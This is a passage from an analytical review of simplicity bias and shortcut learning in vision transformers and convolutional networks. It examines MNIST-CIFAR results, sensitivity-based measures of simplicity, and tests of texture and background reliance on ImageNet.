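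The control is essential for transformers without pre-training. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) compares a ViT with a ResNet-18, both trained from scratch for 500 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the ViT reached 81.4% accuracy and the ResNet 92.8%. On SVHN, which contains colour pictures of digits, their accuracies were similar, at 95.2% and 95.8%. A ViT trained from scratch on MNIST-CIFAR could therefore favour the digit partly because it learns less well from the photographs than a ResNet does.

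The conclusion also leaves open whether self-attention reduces simplicity bias without preventing it, or reduces it only on other kinds of picture. This test is poorly suited to finding such a benefit, because a convolutional network also combines information from both halves by its last layer, and the task doesn't require a network to relate one half to the other. A benefit from processing the whole picture at once seems more likely where an object's overall shape competes with its texture, which Pinto and colleagues tested separately. They also argue that self-attention isn't necessary for robustness, but they base this on ConvNeXt's accuracy on shifted data, not on the digit test.

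### Why the scores cannot rank the two families

Pinto and colleagues write that transformers are "as biased as CNNs" towards spurious features. The table supports only the weaker claim that both families have the bias. Once a network's preference for the digit is strong enough to decide its answer for every picture, it scores about 50% and 100%, and a stronger preference can't change those scores. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B could therefore differ considerably in how much weight they give the photograph and still get the same scores.

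One way around this is to compare the networks' raw scores, as Shah and colleagues did. Another is to make the digit less reliable until the networks start to differ. Graded measures of simplicity can also separate the families, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* reports a stronger bias in a ViT than in two ResNets by one such measure.

It is also unclear how far simplicity explains the preference for the digit. Pinto and colleagues assume that the photographs require more complex features because they contain more colours, shapes and textures, but acknowledge that this definition is subjective. The networks may also prefer the digit because it is a bright figure on a black background and probably predicts the label slightly better than the photograph does. An experiment with one simple cue and one complex cue can't separate these explanations, although Shah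 and colleagues' experiments with synthetic slabs make simplicity a plausible part of the answer.

Equal scores here would not imply equal bias on natural images. In a photograph, the object and its background overlap, and several simple features could each help predict the label, but none matches it every time. Two networks that both rely on a perfect cue may respond differently when the cue is right only 80% of the time.

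### What pre-training should have changed

The networks in this test had seen many vehicles before they saw any MNIST-CIFAR images, so they should already have had features that distinguish a truck from a car. The photograph may therefore have been easier for them than it looks. On the description-length account of Marty and colleagues, they had less of the photograph rule left to learn. One might have expected at least a few of the networks to use both halves of the image.

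Trivedi and colleagues' experiments help to explain why that didn't happen. They started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-1k without labels and used the ten-class version of the pictures. They compared four ways of training:

- training the whole network from scratch;
- full fine-tuning, which updates all the pre-trained weights;
- linear probing, which freezes the pre-trained network and trains only a new last layer;
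- linear probing followed by full fine-tuning.

They then tested the networks on pictures with randomly paired digits, where a network that follows only the digit scores about 10%.

| Training method | Digit matches label in 95% of training pictures | 99% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
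| Probing, then fine-tuning | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |

Pre-training helps. Even when the digit was perfectly reliable, a last layer trained on the frozen network's features relied largely on the photographs. Full fine-tuning lost most of that advantage. The useful features were present before fine-tuning, which either damaged them or led the network to use the digit instead.

A theoretical result is consistent with this. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses a linear network with good pre-trained features and a large shift between training and test data. In this setting, updating all the weights distorts the features and produces higher error on shifted data than linear probing does. Linear probing does worse on in-distribution data, but probing first and then fine-tuning can ease the trade-off. In Trivedi and colleagues' table,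 that combination was the best method when the digit matched the label 95% of the time, but its advantage over probing alone disappeared as that percentage rose.

Fine-tuning normally means updating all the weights. If Pinto and colleagues did this, their result probably depends as much on that step as on the architectures. Some of the thirteen networks might well have used the photograph if their weights had been frozen. Trivedi and colleagues tested only a convolutional network, so their experiment can't show whether a transformer's features survive fine-tuning better. Their result also doesn't fully match the BiT results, because their ResNet-50 stayed well above chance after full fine-tuning, while the BiT networks fell to chance. The two experiments differ in the number of classes, the type of pre-training and the fine-tuning settings, and any of these could explain the mismatch.

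The short training is a less likely explanation, although networks often learn simple features first and might need more than three epochs to learn to use the photograph. All thirteen networks already classified intact pictures perfectly, so they had little error left to learn from. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 for longer on the ten-class pictures, its accuracy on mismatched pairs did not improve in the later stages.

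### Later tests on transformers

Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, trained a ViT on MNIST-CIFAR pictures with a less reliable digit, which matched the vehicle in 90% of the training pictures. The vehicle determined the label. The ViT scored 56.9% on the shifted test pictures, with a spread of 4.3 points. The paper's main text describes the correlation in these test pictures as reversed, while its appendix describes digits and vehicles as evenly mixed. On an even mix, a model that followed only the digit would score 50%. If the mix was even and the ViT classified nearly all the matching pictures correctly, it followed the vehicle in about one in seven of the conflicting ones.

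Nicolicioiu and colleagues then looked at the attention heads separately. Heads that predicted the vehicle well tended to predict the digit badly, and vice versa. Using only the best head raised the score to 64.4%. When they added a training penalty that pushes the heads to depend on different parts of the input, the full network scored 62.3% and its best head 70.1%. They used labelled pictures from the shifted data to pick the best head, so the single-head scores are upper limits on what pruning can achieve. Even so, the ViT had learned more about the vehicles than it used in its ordinary predictions. The study did not test a convolutional network, and the channels of a ResNet might be separable in a similar way.

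Experiments with other artificial cues mostly show both families taking shortcuts. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), which predates the Pinto study, tests a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a small ViT on pictures with several equally predictive cues. Colour was the dominant cue in the pictures of simple drawn shapes. The ViT was trained with SGD and the other two networks with Adam, so this study doesn't compare the architectures on equal terms either. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reports that compact vision transformers, like convolutional networks, can rely on a single-pixel cue and ignore the object.

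*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) compares a small network from each family. The label is one of four shapes, and the texture usually matches it during training. When texture and shape conflicted, the convolutional network was right in 5.6% of cases and the transformer in 3.8%. Both did far better when the order of training changed. The convolutional network reached 81.2% after starting on pictures with random textures, and the transformer reached 64.3% after starting on a mixture of pictures that emphasised structure over texture. The low initial scores have the same limitation as the MNIST-CIFAR results, because both are close to the bottom of the scale.

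*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) does rank the families, and transformers come last. Suhail and Sethi added a white 4×4-pixel patch, whose position indicated the class, to the training pictures of four datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then measured how much accuracy fell on test pictures without the patch. ViTs lost the most on every dataset and convolutional networks the least, with fully connected networks in between. Higher learning rates increased reliance on the patch in all three.

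This ranking may depend heavily on the choice of cue. A ViT's position vectors give it location almost directly, while a convolutional network has to recover the location of a white square by other means, so the cue could be simpler for the ViT. Suhail and Sethi's measure also does not account for how well each network would have learned the clean pictures, and small ViTs are at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10 when trained from scratch.

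## Other measures of simplicity, and whether transformers are more biased towards it

We can't tell from the MNIST-CIFAR scores which family has the stronger bias. Average sensitivity, a measure from the study of Boolean functions, is a graded alternative. By this measure, transformers look more biased towards simplicity than other networks, but it is less clear whether this bias is closely related to ignoring the CIFAR photograph.

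### Average sensitivity

A Boolean function f reads a string of n bits and returns one of two answers. Its sensitivity at a given string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity, s(f), is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings. Dividing s(f) by n gives the probability that flipping one random bit of a random string changes the answer.

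On three bits, a rule that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at every string, because only flipping that bit changes the output. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is even, has a sensitivity of 3 at every string, because flipping any bit changes it. For the majority rule, no single flip changes the output at 000 or 111, but two of the three possible flips change it at each of the other six strings, so the average sensitivity is 12/8 = 1.5.

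| Rule | s(f) on 3 bits | s(f) on 21 bits | Chance that one random flip changes the answer, 21 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Parity of the first two bits | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| Majority | 1.5 | 3.7 | 18% |
| Parity of all bits | 3 | 21 | 100% |

Sensitivity can rank rules differently from the number of linear pieces, which Shah and colleagues count. On 21 bits, majority is more sensitive than the parity of two bits, even though majority needs only one linear piece and the parity needs more.

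Average sensitivity is closely related to frequency. If the two values of a bit are written as 1 and −1, every rule is a sum of products of bits, each with its own coefficient. The first-bit rule is x₁, parity on three bits is x₁x₂x₃, and majority is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. Then

s(f) = sum over all products of (number of bits in the product) × (coefficient)²

For majority, this gives 3 × ¼ + 3 × ¼ = 1.5, as before. A product of many bits changes sign whenever one of them flips, much as a high-frequency wave changes over a short distance. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) therefore compares a preference for low sensitivity to the known preference of other networks for low frequencies. Researchers have also applied frequency-based measures to image models such as CLIP, which learns from captioned images.

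### Transformers and recurrent networks on strings of bits

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one element at a time and keep a running memory. They first gave untrained networks random weights and measured the sensitivity of the resulting rules. When the weights came from a wide range, far more of the transformers than of the LSTMs had very low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights usual in practice, both had low sensitivity, but the transformers' was somewhat lower.

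They then trained the transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, until the networks labelled every string correctly. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks' answers on other strings reflect their own biases. The transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

The preference can help or hurt, depending on the target rule. The parity of four fixed bits out of 40 has a normalised sensitivity of only 0.1. Transformers learned it from 30,000 examples, while LSTMs fitted the training strings perfectly but stayed near 50% accuracy on new ones. LSTMs did learn the parity of all 40 bits, which transformers struggled with. Transformers also learned the four-bit parity when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong, and at first they did not fit the wrong labels.

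Bhattamishra and colleagues don't regard low sensitivity as a direct explanation of the success on four-bit parity. On two datasets for classifying text as positive or negative, they did not find that transformers consistently converge to low-sensitivity functions.

### Sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin attribute the preference to how transformers combine their inputs. Self-attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit out of n usually moves the average by only about 1/n. A transformer that computes parity has to magnify these small differences. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which greatly enlarges a nearly uniform vector. But the magnification depends on a balance among the weights that a slight change upsets.

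Their main theorem states this in terms of sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a small random step in the weights. For a wide transformer with outputs of 1 and −1 on very long strings, sharpness is at least about s(f)/n. For parity this bound is 1, so even a tiny step in the weights makes the outputs wrong. For majority and the first-bit rule the bound tends to 0, so the theorem doesn't rule out low sharpness. Gradient training tends to find flat minima, which would explain why it fails to learn parity even though suitable weights exist. In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for the other rules, which is consistent with this explanation.

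*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) looks at the sensitivity of every string instead of the average. Kövér and colleagues prove that, on long enough inputs, randomly initialised transformers almost never compute rules for which every string has at least one bit whose flip changes the answer. This excludes even the first-bit rule, which has a low average sensitivity, because flipping the first bit always changes its answer. Yet Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers learned one-bit rules on strings of up to 700 bits, so these limits are a poor guide at practical lengths.

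The theory gives no clear reason to expect vision transformers to be less sensitive than convolutional networks. A vision transformer also processes a sequence, usually of 196 patches, and its self-attention averages over them in the same way. However, each patch is a list of 768 numbers, so it has no single opposite value to flip to. The theorems also concern inputs that keep getting longer, while the number of patches is fixed. The experiments compare transformers with recurrent networks rather than convolutional ones. A ResNet also averages its last feature map over all positions before it computes a label, so a change in one small region might have little effect there too.

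### Noise in a single patch

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2024) extended the measure to images in *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, published in 2025 as *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*. They add random noise to each patch of an image in turn and define sensitivity as the share of these tests in which the predicted label changes. They used training images to find out which rules training favours, and compared networks with similar accuracy.

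| Pictures | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121: 36.7%; ConvMixer: 8.3%; ResNet-18: 8.3% | ViT-small: 0.50%; ViT-simple: 0.14% |
| SVHN (digits in colour) | ResNet-18: 5.2% | ViT-small: 1.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Three-hidden-layer network: 4.5% | ViT-small: 1.0% |
| ImageNet-1k | ConvNeXt: 3.4% | ViT-L/16: 1.9% |

The transformers are less sensitive in every row, but the gap varies a lot. ResNet-18 is about 16 times as sensitive as ViT-small on CIFAR-10, while ConvNeXt is less than twice as sensitive as ViT-L/16 on ImageNet. The two ImageNet networks are pre-trained and much closer to what people use. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 are both convolutional, but their sensitivities on CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of more than four.

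ConvMixer cuts the image into patches as a ViT does, but has no self-attention. Its sensitivity is the same as ResNet-18's, so using patches doesn't explain the ViTs' low sensitivity. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-attention, though, because ConvMixer also uses convolutions where a ViT uses small two-layer networks. The optimiser seems to matter little, since training ViT-small with Adam instead of SGD raised its sensitivity only slightly.

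The kind of noise matters much more. When Vasudeva and colleagues spread weaker noise over the whole picture, the predicted label changed in 1.7% of cases for ResNet-18 and 0.8% for ViT-small. The gap on CIFAR-10 fell from about sixteenfold to twofold. They prefer noise in single patches because it separates transformers from other networks more clearly. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a measure to identify transformers, but a poor argument that transformers are simpler, because it selects the measure by the size of the difference it produces. Noise in one patch may also favour a ViT, because its first layer confines the noise to a single vector.

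### The link to robustness

Vasudeva and colleagues next tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The two ViTs were more accurate than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on almost all corruptions. Their advantage on noise is unsurprising because the networks were selected by their response to noise, but the ViTs also did better on several weather and digital effects.

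This is only a correlation across four networks, so they also lowered the sensitivity of ViT-small directly. One version added noisy copies of the pictures to the training set. The other penalised the squared difference between the network's outputs for a picture and for the same picture with one noisy patch. Both versions lowered the network's sensitivity and made it more accurate on corrupted pictures, especially those with noise or blur.

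This is better evidence that low sensitivity contributes to robustness, because the architecture stays the same. The evidence is strongest for corruptions that resemble the training noise. The test images also keep both the object and its background, so a network that recognises cows by the grass could do well on all of them.

### Noise stability

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose replacing average sensitivity. They argue that it was designed for bits and doesn't extend naturally to real numbers, and that it fails to capture how strongly language models depend on a few tokens (words or word pieces).

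The second objection is weaker than it looks. In the tested sequences of 256 tokens, only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence on the output, while a theorem based on average sensitivity allows up to 1,024. But at most ten tokens can each have a tenth of any total, so the comparison shows that the theorem's bound is loose and is little evidence about transformers in particular.

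Their alternative, noise stability, disturbs all inputs at once. If X is a random input and Z is independent noise of the same kind, then

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z

Stab(f) = average of f(X) × f(Y)

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original input remains. For bits, ρ = 0.9 means flipping each bit with a probability of 5%. The first-bit rule then has a stability of 0.9, while parity on n bits has a stability of 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.73 for three bits and 0.12 for twenty. A product of k bits contributes its squared coefficient times ρᵏ, so for a given coefficient, the contribution shrinks exponentially as k grows.

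This gives tighter bounds on how much a model relies on complex combinations of its inputs. For the language model RoBERTa, the upper bound on the weight of terms with 15 or more tokens fell from 0.19 to 0.02. Rewarding noise stability during training also helped transformers learn modular addition and a noisy parity task in about 35% less time.

Haris and colleagues did not test images or convolutional networks. Noise stability is closer to adding noise to the whole image than to disturbing one patch, and the gap between ViT-small and ResNet-18 shrank to a factor of two under whole-image noise. Measuring noise stability on images would therefore probably make the two families look more alike.

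### When noisy inputs favour the wrong rule

Low sensitivity protects a trained network against noise in its input. If each bit flips with probability p, the answer changes with probability at most p × s(f). *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which the network is trained on noisy inputs and tested on clean ones. Each training label is the correct one for the clean string.

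Noise of this kind can make a simpler rule the best one for the training data. Suppose the target answer is "yes" only when three bits are all 1, and each bit has a 30% chance of flipping. Even when the network sees 111, the chance that the clean string was 111 is only 0.7³ = 34%, so the best guess is "no" for every string, a rule with zero sensitivity. Peters and colleagues prove that for random rules on a large number n of bits, the best predictor from noisy inputs is less sensitive on average than the target. By their formula, its average sensitivity is about 0.34n when each bit has a 20% chance of flipping, compared with 0.5n for the target.

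In one experiment, transformers were trained on 3,200 random rules that each depend on five to eight bits. They came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but generally failed to learn the target rule. Fitting the noisy data well was enough to cause this failure, so the failure is not by itself evidence of simplicity bias.

To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues chose a target rule and a much less sensitive alternative that are almost equally accurate on noisy strings. Transformers converged on the alternative. They learned the target when the training objective also rewarded sensitivity, but only within a narrow range of reward sizes. LSTMs, which have a weaker bias towards low sensitivity, also failed because they memorised the training strings.

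Parity and majority on an odd number of bits are exceptions. They are still the best rules when the inputs are noisy, and transformers beat LSTMs on sparse versions of them. The failures also require fairly high noise rates, which natural data may not have. Still, something similar could happen with photographs if blur or occlusion often hides the core feature during training. A coarser rule may then fit the training pictures just as well, and a preference for low sensitivity would favour it.

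### Whether one set of biases suits every task

A bias that helps on four-bit parity but hurts on full parity can't be best for both. To test how far this conflict extends, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, replaced the transformer's activation functions and attention softmax with adjustable curves, and fitted these curves to one task using held-out data. They then froze the curves and trained new networks on the same task or a different one.

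The gains were large on small algorithmic tasks. For example, networks learned to add four-digit numbers two to three times faster. Few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the tuned networks did worse than a standard transformer. The improvements on English text and computer code were small but transferred much better. Standard transformers therefore seem close to a good compromise for language, but their biases suit arithmetic badly.

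Teney and colleagues did not run experiments on vision, so their results can't show whether a ViT's biases suit photographs better than a ResNet's. The results do weaken the idea that each family has one fixed bias, because changing only the activation function often changed what a transformer learned easily. ViTs and ResNets normally use different activation functions, which is another difference that the patch-noise comparison doesn't control for.

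### Low sensitivity can come from relying on one easy feature

Vasudeva and colleagues also ran an experiment on artificial sequences, which shows that low sensitivity and robustness do not always occur together. Each sequence contained two clues to its class, and either one was enough for perfect accuracy. One clue was a single token unique to the class. The other was a vote among many different tokens, most of which pointed to the right class.

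In the first version, the unique token appeared three times and the vote was 3 to 2. Replacing one token could never remove the unique token but could easily overturn the vote, so the rule based on the unique token had the lower sensitivity (0 against 0.29). A small self-attention network learned that rule, and its accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers swapped in the other class's unique token at test time. In the second version, the unique token appeared once and the vote was 12 to 5, which made the vote the less sensitive rule (0 against 0.03). The network then used the vote, and its accuracy stayed high after the swap. The network learned the less sensitive rule in both versions, but whether that rule still worked after the swap depended on how the researchers had built the sequences.

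The same can happen in a photograph. Suppose cows stand on grass and camels on sand in every training picture, the background fills 120 of the 196 patches, and the animal's head fits in one patch. Two hypothetical rules that both classify every training picture correctly compare as follows.

| Rule | Label changes when one patch is noisy | Accuracy with a randomly drawn background |
| --- | --- | --- |
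| "Cow" if more patches show grass than sand | Never | 50% |
| "Cow" if the head looks like a cow's | At most 1 patch in 196 | 100% |

The grass rule is simpler by patch sensitivity and more robust to local noise, but it is the rule that fails on a beach. A rule that combined evidence from the animal's whole body could also have low sensitivity and still work when the background changes. A low score therefore means that a network uses evidence from many patches, which may or may not belong to the object. Backgrounds are large and repetitive, so a preference for low sensitivity could even make a network rely on them more.

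This is why a transformer can look more biased than a convolutional network in one test, equally biased in another, and more robust in a third. ViT-L/16 was less sensitive than ConvNeXt to noise in ImageNet patches, and in Pinto and colleagues' experiment it was the only network that seemed to use the photograph a little. One network is too few to show whether the two results are connected.

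## Reliance on texture and background in natural images

Pinto and colleagues ran two tests on the thirteen networks from their MNIST-CIFAR experiment. The tests measure how much ImageNet classifiers depend on particular cues in natural images, one for surface texture and one for background.

### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made images whose shape and texture come from different objects, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. "Cat" counts as a shape decision, "elephant" as a texture decision, and any other answer as neither. People chose the shape almost every time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), while the four networks in the study leaned towards the texture.

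Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found something similar in VGG-19, a convolutional network older than ResNet. They showed it 40 silhouettes, each filled with the texture of a different object. VGG-19 identified the shape in 5 cases, and the correct shape ranked 209th among its outputs on average. Texture affected its classifications more than shape did for animals, but less than shape did for artefacts and other rigid objects.

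Researchers summarise a cue-conflict test in two ways:

shape accuracy = shape decisions / all pictures

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) shows how far shape accuracy and shape bias can differ. Five networks saw cue-conflict pictures in which only the outer contour carried information about shape. On average, they named the shape in 35% of trials, the texture in 27%, and neither in 38%. Their shape accuracy was therefore 35%, but their shape bias was 35 / (35 + 27) = 56%, because shape bias counts only answers that match one of the two cues. People told to judge by shape were right in 87% of trials.

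A network may have low shape accuracy because it classifies images by texture, or because it can't classify such unusual images reliably. Pinto and colleagues report only accuracy, which is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

### The background test

ImageNet-9 consists of ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad classes. Its makers cut out the object and pasted it onto the background of another picture. In the "mixed-same" version, the new background comes from a picture of the same class. In the "mixed-random" version, it comes from a different class picked at random. The measure of background reliance is the difference in accuracy:

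background gap = accuracy on mixed-same − accuracy on mixed-random

ConvNeXt-B, for example, scored 93.95% on mixed-same and 90.42% on mixed-random, a gap of 3.53 points. It therefore made about 35 more errors per 1,000 pictures when the background was misleading than when it fit the object. The gap would be zero for a network that ignored backgrounds and close to 100 points for one that relied only on backgrounds, since the second network would do well on mixed-same and get nearly everything wrong on mixed-random.

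Cutting and pasting lowers accuracy even when the background fits, so comparing mixed-random with the unedited pictures would be misleading. Between the unedited pictures and mixed-same, ConvNeXt-B loses 4 points and the BiT networks lose 10 to 15, which is more than any of the BiT networks then loses to a misleading background.

### Results for the thirteen networks

| Network | Mixed-same (%) | Mixed-random (%) | Background gap (points) | Cue-conflict accuracy (%) |
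| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT-R50×1 | 83.2 | 76.2 | 7.0 | 31.1 |
| BiT-R50×3 | 85.1 | 80.2 | 4.9 | 33.1 |
| BiT-R101×1 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 6.1 | 32.8 |
| BiT-R101×3 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| BiT-R152×2 | 80.1 | 75.1 | 5.0 | 35.5 |
| BiT-R152×4 | 81.2 | 75.3 | 5.8 | 37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 94.0 | 90.4 | 3.5 | 30.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 95.2 | 91.6 | 3.6 | 35.2 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 95.2 | 92.3 | 2.9 | 37.0 |
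| ViT-B/16 | 92.4 | 88.0 | 4.3 | 30.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 4.0 | 47.2 |
| Swin-B | 90.9 | 86.5 | 4.5 | 27.0 |
| Swin-L | 93.0 | 88.5 | 4.5 | 30.1 |

ConvNeXt depends least on the background, with gaps of 2.9 to 3.6 points, and BiT depends most, with gaps of 4.5 to 7.0. Both are convolutional. All four transformers have gaps between 4.0 and 4.5. The average gap is 4.8 points for the convolutional networks and 4.3 for the transformers. This half-point difference is small compared with the four-point spread among the convolutional networks, so a network's family is a poor predictor of its gap.

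Pinto and colleagues also write that some of the largest BiT models rely on backgrounds no more than ViT-B/16 and the Swins do. Their table only partly supports this. BiT-R101×3 and Swin-L both have a gap of 4.52 points, but no BiT model matches ViT-B/16, and the largest has a gap of 5.8. ConvNeXt supports their point that a network can do well here without self-attention much better.

On texture, the two families have nearly the same average accuracy, 33.9% for the convolutional networks and 33.8% for the transformers. The transformers vary far more, from 27.0% for Swin-B to 47.2% for ViT-L/16. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 1,280, so ViT-B/16 beat ConvNeXt-B by two pictures. ViT-L/16 beat the next-best network by 128 pictures, which is too large a lead to be explained by the choice of test pictures.

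ViT-L/16 was also the only network that seemed to use the photograph a little in the MNIST-CIFAR test. Its background gap is larger than that of any ConvNeXt, however, so a large ViT doesn't necessarily resist easy cues in general. Swin-L, the other large transformer, has the second-lowest cue-conflict accuracy of all thirteen networks. Something about ViT-L/16, perhaps its size or training, helps with repainted pictures but not with backgrounds.

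The two tests also rank the BiT models very differently. These models have the largest background gaps, but all of them beat ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-B and both Swins on the cue-conflict pictures. Even BiT-R50×1, with 25 million weights, beats Swin-L, which has 195 million. Texture reliance and background reliance are evidently separate properties, and a single label such as "biased towards spurious features" does not distinguish them.

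Pinto and colleagues say that the Swins rely on texture even more heavily than ConvNeXt, but shape accuracy alone doesn't establish this. Swin-B could have the lower shape accuracy and still follow the texture less often if more of its answers match neither the shape nor the texture. Counting each model's texture decisions would show which one follows the texture more often.

In the MNIST-CIFAR test, a misleading digit changed nearly every answer, while here a misleading background lowers accuracy by at most 7 points. This is probably because ImageNet backgrounds predict the label imperfectly, so a network that never learned to recognise the objects would have made many errors in training. Networks rely entirely on one cue when that cue predicts the label perfectly, and neither family does this on ordinary photographs.

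### Earlier reports that favoured transformers

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022 that vision transformers have weaker biases towards texture and background than convolutional networks. Pinto and colleagues object that the comparison included only "extremely simple" convolutional networks. Their own table shows that the choice of convolutional network can reverse the result for background. ViT-B/16 has a gap of 4.3 points, so it looks clearly less dependent on the background than BiT-R50×1, with a gap of 7.0, but more dependent than ConvNeXt-B, with a gap of 3.5. All three networks were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, so ConvNeXt-B must do better than BiT because of its design, its training recipe or both.

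The texture result is about the same for both convolutional networks. BiT-R50×1 and ConvNeXt-B each score about 31% on the cue-conflict pictures, as does ViT-B/16, so any advantage for transformers on texture would have to come from ViT-L/16 alone.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported in 2021 that patch size also affects how ViTs do on these tests, so transformers with different patch sizes may give different results. Both ViTs in the later study use 16-pixel patches. Swin starts from 4-pixel patches but also restricts attention to small windows, and either could contribute to its low cue-conflict scores.

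### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict test exaggerates texture bias. Style transfer repaints the whole picture, including the background. When a picture of a cat is repainted with elephant skin, the skin covers far more area than the cat's outline, so a network that adds up local evidence from every position gets more evidence for "elephant" than for "cat". The transferred texture also brings colour and bits of contour. Human participants in the original study answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

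They also object to forced choices in general. When two cues conflict, the network may just follow the more conspicuous one, so the outcome doesn't show how well it would perform if either cue were missing.

Burgert and colleagues therefore weaken one cue at a time and leave the others as intact as they can. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 16 everyday categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and made four altered versions of each:

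- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the tiles, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to shades of grey.

Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose a category from a list of names. No one saw more than one version of the same picture. The networks got the same pictures, and an answer counted only if the network gave the correct category a total probability above 50%.

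The score is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. For example, a ResNet-50 with basic training classified 95.4% of the originals correctly and scored 27.6% on pictures with local shape disrupted, so it classified 26% of those pictures correctly (0.954 × 0.276).

| | Weights (millions) | Global shape disrupted (%) | Local shape disrupted (%) | Texture reduced (%) | Colour removed (%) |
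| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | – | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 26 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 26 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 30 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvMixer | 21 | 92.0 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 29 | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ViT | 87 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 87 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
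| Swin | 88 | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 87 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling small tiles preserves the texture inside each one, so a network that classified by texture alone would lose little accuracy. But the basic ResNet-50 loses nearly three quarters of its accuracy with 37-pixel tiles and only about a sixth with 75-pixel tiles. This suggests that it needs structures, such as a paw or a wheel, that fit in the larger tiles but not the smaller ones. Burgert and colleagues call such structures local shape and conclude that convolutional networks mainly rely on it.

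That is good evidence against the idea that these networks use only texture. The evidence that texture matters less than local shape is weaker, because the alterations differ in strength. On the researchers' scale, 6×6 shuffling leaves about 18% of the shape information in a picture, while the bilateral filter leaves about 52% of the texture. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy after losing half of the texture might still lose much more without the other half. However, further tests that suppressed two cues at once agreed with the main result. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

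The rows in which only the training changes are the most useful for comparing the families. The modern recipe raised ResNet-50's score with disrupted local shape from 28% to 62%. DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT but a different training history, scores 73% compared with ViT's 64%. ViT is only two or three points ahead of ConvNeXt and the modern ResNet-50. Training explains more of the variation in this column than self-attention does, but it doesn't explain all of it, since EfficientNet scored only 24% with an up-to-date recipe.

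DeiT and Swin beat every convolutional network in the study, but they also have about three times as many weights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of family from that of size. Some training recipes also blank out pieces of the picture, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may make a network less sensitive to shuffled tiles for reasons unrelated to shape.

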